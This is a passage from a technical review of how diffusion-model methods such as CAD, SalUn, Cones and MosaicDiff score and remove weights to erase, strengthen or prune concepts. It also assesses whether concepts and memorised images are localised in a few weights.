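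Nguyen and colleagues checked the estimate by removing a small random set of weights from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and comparing the measured change in J with the sum of the weights' scores. They repeated this 1,000 times and report a good correlation. This supports the straight-line estimate for random sets, but CAD's edits remove the weights with the most extreme scores, where the estimate is more likely to be too large. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the error, since predictions that were all twice the true change would correlate perfectly.

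For the edit itself, they removed the highest-scoring 0.1% of weights, taking them from the feed-forward layers of the network. They generated 500 images per class and recorded the percentage that a classifier recognised:

| Erased class | That class, before | That class, after | Other classes, before | Other classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 96.2 | 2.0 | 76.2 | 68.9 |
| Tench (a fish) | 80.4 | 0.2 | 77.9 | 72.7 |
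| Garbage truck | 85.6 | 3.8 | 77.4 | 63.7 |
| Cassette player | 7.2 | 0.4 | 86.1 | 80.1 |
| Average of all ten | 78.2 | 1.8 | 78.2 | 71.2 |

Removing weights at random would probably not affect one class so much more than the others, so the scores identify weights that matter especially for the chosen class. But the method also lowers results for the other classes by about seven points. UCE, which rewrites attention weights so that a concept's name leads to something else, averaged 3.3% on the erased class and 78.9% on the others.

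The table also suggests that some of SalUn's high scores reflect only small improvements. For example, its unlearning accuracy for cassette players is 99.8%, but the original model draws a recognisable one only 7.2% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a concept is localised in a small number of weights. This conclusion calls for caution because, in their own tests, the result depended heavily on the type of layer. When they removed weights from the cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt, accuracy was 25.4% for the erased class and 42.3% for the others. When they removed weights from the residual connections, accuracy was 19.0% and 20.9%, so the edit damaged the erased class and the others about equally.

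They also ran two automated attacks that search for prompts to bring an erased concept back. For parachutes, the attacks succeeded in 46% and 56% of attempts. Removing the selected weights evidently stops ordinary prompts from producing parachutes, but the remaining weights can still generate them.

CAD can also strengthen a concept. It sets J to the negative of the denoising loss on five real photographs and removes the weights with the most negative scores. Removing these weights should lower the denoising loss, and Cones selects weights by the same criterion. The percentage of recognisable images rose from 7.2% to 27.6% for cassette players, from 69.0% to 98.2% for chain saws and from 76.2% to 93.8% for churches. Accuracy on other classes fell by up to four points.

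Nguyen and colleagues interpret the removed weights as suppressing the concept. As with Cones, a simpler reading is that deleting weights to lower the loss on some photographs is a form of training on those photographs.

Another way to erase a concept is to enlarge the negative weights instead of removing positive ones. In one experiment, multiplying the negative weights by 2 reduced average accuracy on the erased class to 3.5% and left accuracy on the other classes at 70.6%. By the straight-line estimate, multiplying them by 1.5 should have had half the effect on J, but accuracy hardly changed. Multiplying them by 3 left accuracy on the other classes at only 35.8%. Accuracy need not change linearly with J, but a user can't tell from the scores alone how large a change will work.

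### Keeping different weights at different timesteps

Diff-Pruning, SalUn and CAD each apply the same edit at every timestep. More recent pruning methods let the network use different weights at different stages of generation.

Guo, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *MosaicDiff*, divide generation into three stages and prune a separate copy of the network for each. They don't use the gradient of the denoising loss. Their method extends Optimal Brain Surgeon, including its adjustment of the remaining weights, to whole columns of a layer's weight matrix W, and its scores predict the error in that layer's output. For a single column c, the score is

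Σᵢ Wᵢ꜀² / [H⁻¹]꜀꜀

where H = XᵀX and X contains the layer's inputs. To make the scores specific to a stage, the inputs come from pictures with the amount of noise found in that stage.

A formula based on the noise schedule guides how much to prune at each stage. In one test on DiT-XL/2, a transformer that generates 256 × 256 pixel images, 60% of the prunable weights were pruned for the first and noisiest 45% of the process, 4% for the middle 45%, and 10% for the final 10%.

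With 30% removed overall and 20 generation steps, the results were:

| Pruning | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 3.48 |
| One network for all timesteps | 40.89 |
| Three stages, 30% removed from each | 33.21 |
| Three stages, different amounts removed | 3.22 |

Choosing different weights for each stage helped a little, but most of the improvement came from changing how many weights were removed at each stage. Similarly, in pruning before training, the proportion of weights removed from each layer mattered more than which individual weights were removed.

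Guo and colleagues also compared their method, MosaicDiff, with Diff-Pruning at 50 generation steps, without further training. MosaicDiff had an FID of 2.24 and Diff-Pruning had one of 180.76. The gap is weak evidence against gradient scores in particular, because Diff-Pruning relies on further training and the two methods also differ in their stages and in whether they adjust the remaining weights.

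The best amounts to prune vary between models. *Diff-ES* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the formula with an evolutionary search. The search starts with a set of schedules, each giving the amount to prune at 10 or 20 stages. In each round, the program makes new schedules by pruning one stage more and another less, generates a few images with each, and keeps the four schedules with the best automatic quality scores. The network loads the weights for each stage as needed, which avoids keeping several full copies in memory.

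On DiT, the search found a schedule similar to MosaicDiff's, with most of the pruning in the noisy early stages. On SDXL, a text-to-image model with 2.6 billion weights, it found nearly the opposite, pruning the middle more than the beginning and end. Diff-Pruning's mixed results from dropping noisy timesteps also suggest that no single rule about which timesteps matter suits every model.

With the same Optimal Brain Surgeon scores, the searched schedules gave these FIDs:

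| Model and share removed | Unpruned | MosaicDiff | Diff-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT, about 43% | 4.49 | 6.13 | 4.25 |
| DiT, 50% | 4.49 | 22.29 | 12.86 |
| SDXL, 30% | 25.46 | 59.09 | 25.87 |

The gap on SDXL may depend on the test settings, since Guo and colleagues reported an FID of 28.37 for MosaicDiff with the same share removed. OBS-Diff, which uses one pruned network for all timesteps, reached 28.49 in tests by Liu and colleagues, so varying the weights by timestep brought only a modest gain on this model. The speed gain was also modest, at about 10% in one comparison where Diff-ES removed 30% of SDXL's prunable weights.

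Even with a searched schedule, the scoring method made a large difference on DiT. Removing 31% of the weights using Optimal Brain Surgeon scores gave an FID of 3.63. Removing only 19% with Wanda, which doesn't adjust the remaining weights, gave an FID of 121.33.

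## What diffusion models add to earlier weight scoring

CAD, SalUn and Cones all use derivatives to select weights in diffusion models. Their formulas come almost unchanged from earlier work on other networks, so anything new must come from the functions they differentiate or from how diffusion models generate images.

### The same formulas

Before dividing by the total, SNIP scores a weight by

|wᵢ · ∂L/∂wᵢ|

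and CAD scores it by

wᵢ · ∂J/∂wᵢ

The formulas for SNIP and CAD differ only in whether they keep the sign and in which function they differentiate, but the two methods remove weights from different parts of the ranking. If three weights have weight-gradient products of 5, −5 and 0.1, SNIP removes the third because it has little effect in either direction. CAD removes the first to weaken a concept, so its score must keep the sign. Mozer and Smolensky had already kept the sign when scoring units in 1989.

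SalUn's mask is a threshold on the plain gradient, which Simonyan and colleagues used to score pixels and Levin and colleagues used to score weights. The rule does not depend on diffusion. Fan and colleagues also used it on classifiers, and Tran and Le start from the same absolute gradient in a method only for classifiers.

*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) filters patterns of weights instead of single weights. It uses singular value decomposition to split a layer's matrix of gradients into simple patterns, each covering the whole matrix, and by default keeps half of them. If every entry of a 2 × 2 gradient matrix is 1, a threshold selects either all the weights or none, but the decomposition gives one pattern that accounts for the whole matrix. This calculation would also work on other kinds of network.

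### Cones and integrated gradients

The simplest version of Cones samples values between zero and the trained weight w, multiplies each value by the derivative at that point, and adds up the products. This resembles integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, except that integrated gradients multiplies every derivative by the full distance w. Because Cones multiplies by the sampled value instead, derivatives taken where the weight is near zero add little to the score.

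For a single weight and evenly spaced values, the average product approaches

(1/w) · ∫₀ʷ u · L′(u) du = L(w) − (average of L between 0 and w)

by integration by parts. Integrated gradients would give L(w) − L(0), the exact effect of deletion with the sign reversed. The simple version of Cones therefore matches path-sampled integrated gradients, the 2026 variant that averages over baselines along the line.

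Take the earlier example of L(w) = ½·4·(w − 0.5)² at w = 0.6, where deletion raises the loss by 0.48. A positive score means that the weight should shrink:

| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Weight times gradient at 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Cones with evenly spaced values | −0.12 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.48 |

Averaging over evenly spaced values along the path corrects the sign. Liu and colleagues instead shrink the weight at each step in proportion to the product. This places more samples where the product is small and is meant to make the selection more cautious. In this example, the weight shrinks from 0.6 towards 0.5, where the derivative is zero, and goes no further. Every product is positive, so the total is positive too, and a low enough threshold would mark the weight for deletion. The version that Cones uses looks like integrated gradients but can repeat the mistake of a single gradient,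 because it may never sample the values near zero.

### The case for CAD's novelty

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish CAD from SNIP and other pruning methods because pruning removes the weights that matter least, while CAD removes those with the strongest positive or negative effect. They also contrast CAD with earlier studies of where diffusion models store knowledge, which examined whole layers or activations and looked only for parts that help produce a concept. They present CAD as the first method to show that some weights suppress a concept.

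Cones had already scored single weights in the same model, using the criterion that CAD uses to find weights that suppress a concept, though the contrast with studies of layers is fair. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose, since Cones adds new subjects and CAD strengthens concepts that the model has already learned. Harmful weights were also already known in other networks, such as Evci's small digit classifier.

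CAD is mainly a new application of a known estimate, which it uses to find the individual weights that make a model respond to a particular prompt, and to weaken or strengthen that response. It takes about 66 seconds to erase an object, while Erased Stable Diffusion took about 95 minutes. Like SNIP, CAD is fast because it uses a gradient estimate instead of training.

### Scores that change with the timestep

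A diffusion model's weight gradient depends on the training image, as a classifier's does, but also on the timestep, which sets how much noise is added to the image. *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2024), which studies how to trace outputs back to training examples, shows that the overall size of the gradient for a single image varies greatly between timesteps. Many tracing methods compare weight gradients, so an example can look influential just because the method happened to use a timestep where its gradient is large.

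The same problem can affect weight scores. Suppose two weights have these absolute gradients at two timesteps:

| Weight | First timestep | Second timestep | Sum | Sum after dividing by the largest gradient at each timestep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1.33 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 9 | 1.60 |

The plain sum ranks A first because the first timestep has larger gradients. Giving the timesteps equal influence puts B first. Molchanov and colleagues had dealt with a similar problem in pruning by rescaling each layer's scores.

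*Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) measured the gradient of a model of face photographs before and after training it to forget certain images. The gradient on those images grew at all stages of generation, but most at the middle timesteps. The paper therefore proposes unlearning only at selected timesteps. But its measure sums the squared gradients of all the weights, so it doesn't show whether different weights rank highest at different timesteps.

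*SPARE* (2026) chooses weights and timesteps separately. A gradient mask limits which weights can change. To choose the timesteps, the method switches prompts partway through generation and looks for the steps where the original concept and its replacement diverge. The best steps vary by concept, because some concepts depend on overall shape and others on colour or texture.

CAD averages over timesteps, and Nguyen and colleagues leave scoring each stage of generation separately to future work. MosaicDiff chooses different weights for each stage, but this accounted for little of its improvement.

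### Effects that build up during generation

A diffusion model uses the same weights at every denoising step, so changing one weight affects the image many times. Let xₜ₋₁ be the picture after the step at timestep t. The derivative of the final image x₀ with respect to a weight w is

dx₀/dw = Σₜ (∂x₀/∂xₜ₋₁) · (∂xₜ₋₁/∂w)

The second factor is the weight's direct effect at one step, and the first describes how later steps change that effect. CAD, SalUn and Cones differentiate functions of single noise predictions, so their scores leave out the first factor.

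Because of this omission, a weight that matters at an early step may have a much larger or smaller effect on the image than its score suggests. For example, suppose each of 50 steps multiplies a number by w, and w is 1. Lowering w by 2% lowers the output of a single step by 2% but the final output by 64%. Later steps can also correct errors. If each one halves an earlier error, only about a thousandth of it remains after ten steps.

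Like diffusion models, recurrent networks use the same weights repeatedly, applying them at each position in a sequence, and SNIP's tests included such networks. But training a recurrent network normally sends the gradient back through the whole sequence, which accounts for the links between steps. Diffusion training treats each timestep separately, so the usual gradient doesn't account for the links between timesteps.

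Researchers who trace images back to training examples have already adapted their methods to the full generation process. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Journey TRAK.

*Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) argues that training a model to forget at isolated denoising steps can distort the whole denoising path. Its method instead trains on a gradually growing interval of neighbouring steps.

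### When half the weights were too many

One-step generators turn noise into an image in a single pass through the network. Choi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, tried SalUn on two of them, a Consistency Trajectory Model (CTM) and MeanFlow, both trained on CIFAR-10. Image quality collapsed when SalUn changed its usual 50% of the weights, so they limited it to the top 5%.

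The table shows averages over three classes. "Reduction" is how much less often the model generated the forgotten class, and FID is measured on the other classes (lower is better). Selective Amnesia used the same forgetting objective as SalUn, but with a penalty based on Fisher information instead of a mask.

| Model | FID before | SalUn, reduction (%) | SalUn, FID | Selective Amnesia, reduction (%) | Selective Amnesia, FID |
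|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTM | 4.64 | 60.82 | 42.02 | 72.50 | 51.61 |
| MeanFlow | 8.01 | 75.83 | 32.72 | 80.51 | 41.51 |

Even with the smaller mask, SalUn seriously damaged the other classes. It preserved them better than Selective Amnesia did, but it also removed less of the forgotten class. Without a random 5% mask for comparison, it's unclear how much the gradient scores helped.

The one-step generator's collapse suggests that later denoising steps may repair some of the damage from edits. If repeated denoising only amplified errors, one-step generators should tolerate edits better than ordinary diffusion models. But the objective was also harsh, because it trained the generator to output pure noise in place of the forgotten class, and Choi and colleagues give no measurements for the 50% mask. The result better supports the claim that a threshold chosen for one kind of generator may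 not suit another than any claim about how errors build up.

### Choosing what to differentiate

A classifier outputs a score for each class, so a researcher studying roosters can differentiate the rooster score. A diffusion model outputs a prediction of noise, so the researcher has to build a function that measures how strongly the model expresses a concept, such as a parachute.

To erase a concept, CAD compares the model's predictions for the concept's prompt and for an empty prompt. Nguyen and colleagues use the ordinary denoising loss to strengthen concepts but not to erase them, because earlier work found that it gave worse results for erasing. A weight's score for erasing a parachute therefore measures something different from its score for strengthening one, and a weight that helps with erasing may not help with strengthening.

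Some reasonable objectives would give no ranking of the weights. The squared difference between the edited model's prediction and the original model's has a zero gradient before any edit, just as Kullback–Leibler divergence does in attribution patching. Earlier weight scoring also needed a good objective, but it had an obvious default that diffusion models lack.

### Does a concept sit in a few weights?

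Nguyen and colleagues claim that a few weights hold a concept. Part of their evidence is a check of CAD's scores, but they ran that check on random sets of weights rather than the high-scoring sets that CAD removes.

A simple case shows how much this can matter. Let D be the difference between the two noise predictions in CAD's erasing objective J, treated as a single number, so that J = D². Suppose each weight contributes a fixed amount to D. Removing weights that together contribute C gives

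predicted drop in J = 2DC
actual drop in J = 2DC − C²

With D = 1, a random set might contribute 0.01. The predicted drop is then 0.02, very close to the actual drop of 0.0199. A set that erases the concept completely contributes 1, so the predicted drop is 2, twice the actual drop of 1.

In this example the weights still have the right order, because the overestimate comes from removing many of them together. In a real network, interactions between weights could change the order too. A better check would remove more and more of the highest-scoring weights and measure J each time.

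In each linear layer it edits, CAD removes at most a fixed percentage of the weights in each row of the matrix. With a limit of 0.1%, a row of 5,000 weights can lose at most five. Because this rule spreads the removals over many rows, CAD shows that removing a small, widely scattered set of weights is enough to suppress a concept, but it can't show that the concept is concentrated in one part of the network.

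### Memorised images that came back

Memorised images give a stronger test of the idea. Some diffusion models reproduce training pictures almost exactly when given the original caption, and two papers reported that this depended on a small part of the network. *Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek et al., 2024) concluded that a few units, and sometimes just one, were responsible for memorising a picture. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (Chavhan, Bohdal et al., 2024) found that different groups of memorised captions led to very similar selections of under 1% of the weights examined.

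Neither method uses gradients. NeMo looks for units whose activations are unusually strong for a memorised caption, then checks which ones it needs to switch off. The other method uses Wanda, whose scores also depend on activations.

Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Dori*, tested whether the pictures were really gone. After pruning, they searched for other inputs that would make the model produce the same pictures:

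| Pruning method | Reproduced from the original caption (%) | Reproduced from other inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo | 20 | 99 |
| Wanda | 0 | 72 |

The same search almost never reproduced pictures that the model hadn't memorised, so it wasn't simply forcing the model to draw new ones. Pruning had mostly broken the link between a caption and its picture, but the rest of the network could still produce the picture. This fits *Finding NeMo*'s own caution that the selected units trigger the copying but other parts of the network carry it out.

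The selections were also inconsistent. When different inputs produced the same picture, Wanda's selections usually overlapped by less than 0.6, about the same as for different pictures. NeMo's measured overlap was higher, partly because Kowalczuk and colleagues counted a layer as perfect agreement if NeMo selected nothing there.

NeMo and Wanda also selected weights in different places, but this is weaker evidence against localisation. NeMo searches cross-attention layers and Wanda searches feed-forward layers, so they couldn't have chosen the same weights.

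Retraining all the weights worked much better, leaving only 2% of the pictures recoverable. Pruning 10% of the weights with Wanda instead of 1% also removed the memorised pictures but badly damaged the model's other images.

These results show that a concept isn't necessarily stored in the weights whose removal makes it disappear. The same caution applies to CAD, since automated attacks could bring erased parachutes back. However, the results don't show that gradient scores fail in the same way, and one exact picture is different from a general concept such as a parachute.

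### Concepts that share activations

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that erasing one concept thoroughly must damage others if the model represents them in similar ways. They define entanglement, κ, as the share of a concept's region of activations that overlaps with the regions of other concepts. Their bound is

γ ≥ κ · (1 − ε) / L

where γ limits the average change in activations for other concepts, ε limits how often any prompt can still produce the erased concept, and L limits how fast the chance of drawing a concept can change with the activations. With ε and L fixed, doubling κ doubles the minimum change.

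The bound depends on strong assumptions. For example, the full proof adds a regularity assumption to connect κ, which is a share of the erased concept's region, with γ, which averages over prompts for other concepts. If the erased concept were "labrador" and its whole region lay inside the region for "dog", κ would be 1, even if only 5% of dog prompts fell in the shared part.

The experiments support the general pattern. Averaged over five concepts, none of 13 erasure methods removed the target from more than 90% of images while keeping more than 80% of the original accuracy on related concepts. SalUn removed the target from 93.7% of images, but kept 58.4% of the accuracy on related concepts and 90.2% on unrelated ones. STEREO, one of the most thorough methods, kept 32% of the accuracy on related concepts when erasing castles (κ = 0.27), but only 2% when erasing dogs (κ = 0.89).

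The measured overlap also depends on the timestep. For castles it was 0.27 halfway through generation but 0.77 at the tenth of 50 steps. The order of the concepts was more stable, and Wang and colleagues base their claims on it.

CAD's main test provides little evidence about whether erasing one concept affects closely related ones. Its ten classes include only one dog breed and one fish, so the test couldn't show whether erasing a tench also harms other fish. In a separate test on painting styles, Nguyen and colleagues found that removing one painter's style could affect a similar painter's, and they acknowledge that some weights may contribute to several concepts.

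### Locating layers by intervention

Activation patching tests location more directly. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) describes it as a common way to find out what different layers of a diffusion model do.

*Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* used patching to study the words that models draw inside images, such as the text on a sign. Attention layers with less than 1% of a model's weights controlled which words appeared. The result held for several model designs, and training only those layers improved the text. This is good evidence that a few layers control one narrow ability, but other layers may still be needed to draw the letters.

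Patching has limits too. *ActErase* (2026) warns that replacing all of a layer's activations often disturbs unrelated parts of the image, so it uses a mask to replace only some of them. The layer that patching identifies also isn't necessarily the best one to edit. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Hase and colleagues in which editing other layers of a language model could also change its stored facts.

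Methods also differ in the scale at which they localise a concept. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that select single weights, units, modules, whole blocks or generation steps. Success at one of these scales doesn't show that a concept is localised at another.

### How much is new

Diffusion models have added new uses for weight scores and new choices about how to compute them, but the basic formulas are old. The choice of objective has the clearest practical effect because it lets a researcher aim an edit at one prompt. Timesteps and repeated denoising complicate scoring, but CAD, SalUn and Cones don't account for differences between timesteps or for links between denoising steps. The evidence doesn't show that a few weights store a concept.

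| Element | Earlier precedent | What diffusion changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed weight times gradient (CAD) | Skeletonization for units, SNIP for weights | The score concerns a model's response to a prompt | Edits affect the chosen class most, but the accuracy check used random sets |
| Gradient threshold (SalUn) | Plain gradient maps, filter saliency | The rule stays the same, but the share of weights may need to change | A 50% mask failed on one-step generators, and the random-mask comparison used only sample images |
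| Sum of products as a weight shrinks (Cones) | Integrated gradients | The loss concerns a subject in a few photographs | The edits work, but the samples may not reach zero |
| Timesteps | Rescaling scores by layer | Gradient size also depends on the noise level | Direct measurements of total gradients, less evidence on the ranking of weights |
| Repeated denoising | Recurrent networks | The training gradient leaves out links between steps | Follows from the chain rule, but its effect on rankings is unclear |
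| Choice of objective | Choice of output measure in patching | There is no ready-made score for a concept | CAD uses different objectives to erase and to strengthen |
| Storage in a few weights | Searches for circuits and responsible filters | Many inputs can lead to the same image | Most memorised images survived pruning, though patching found a few layers that control drawn text |
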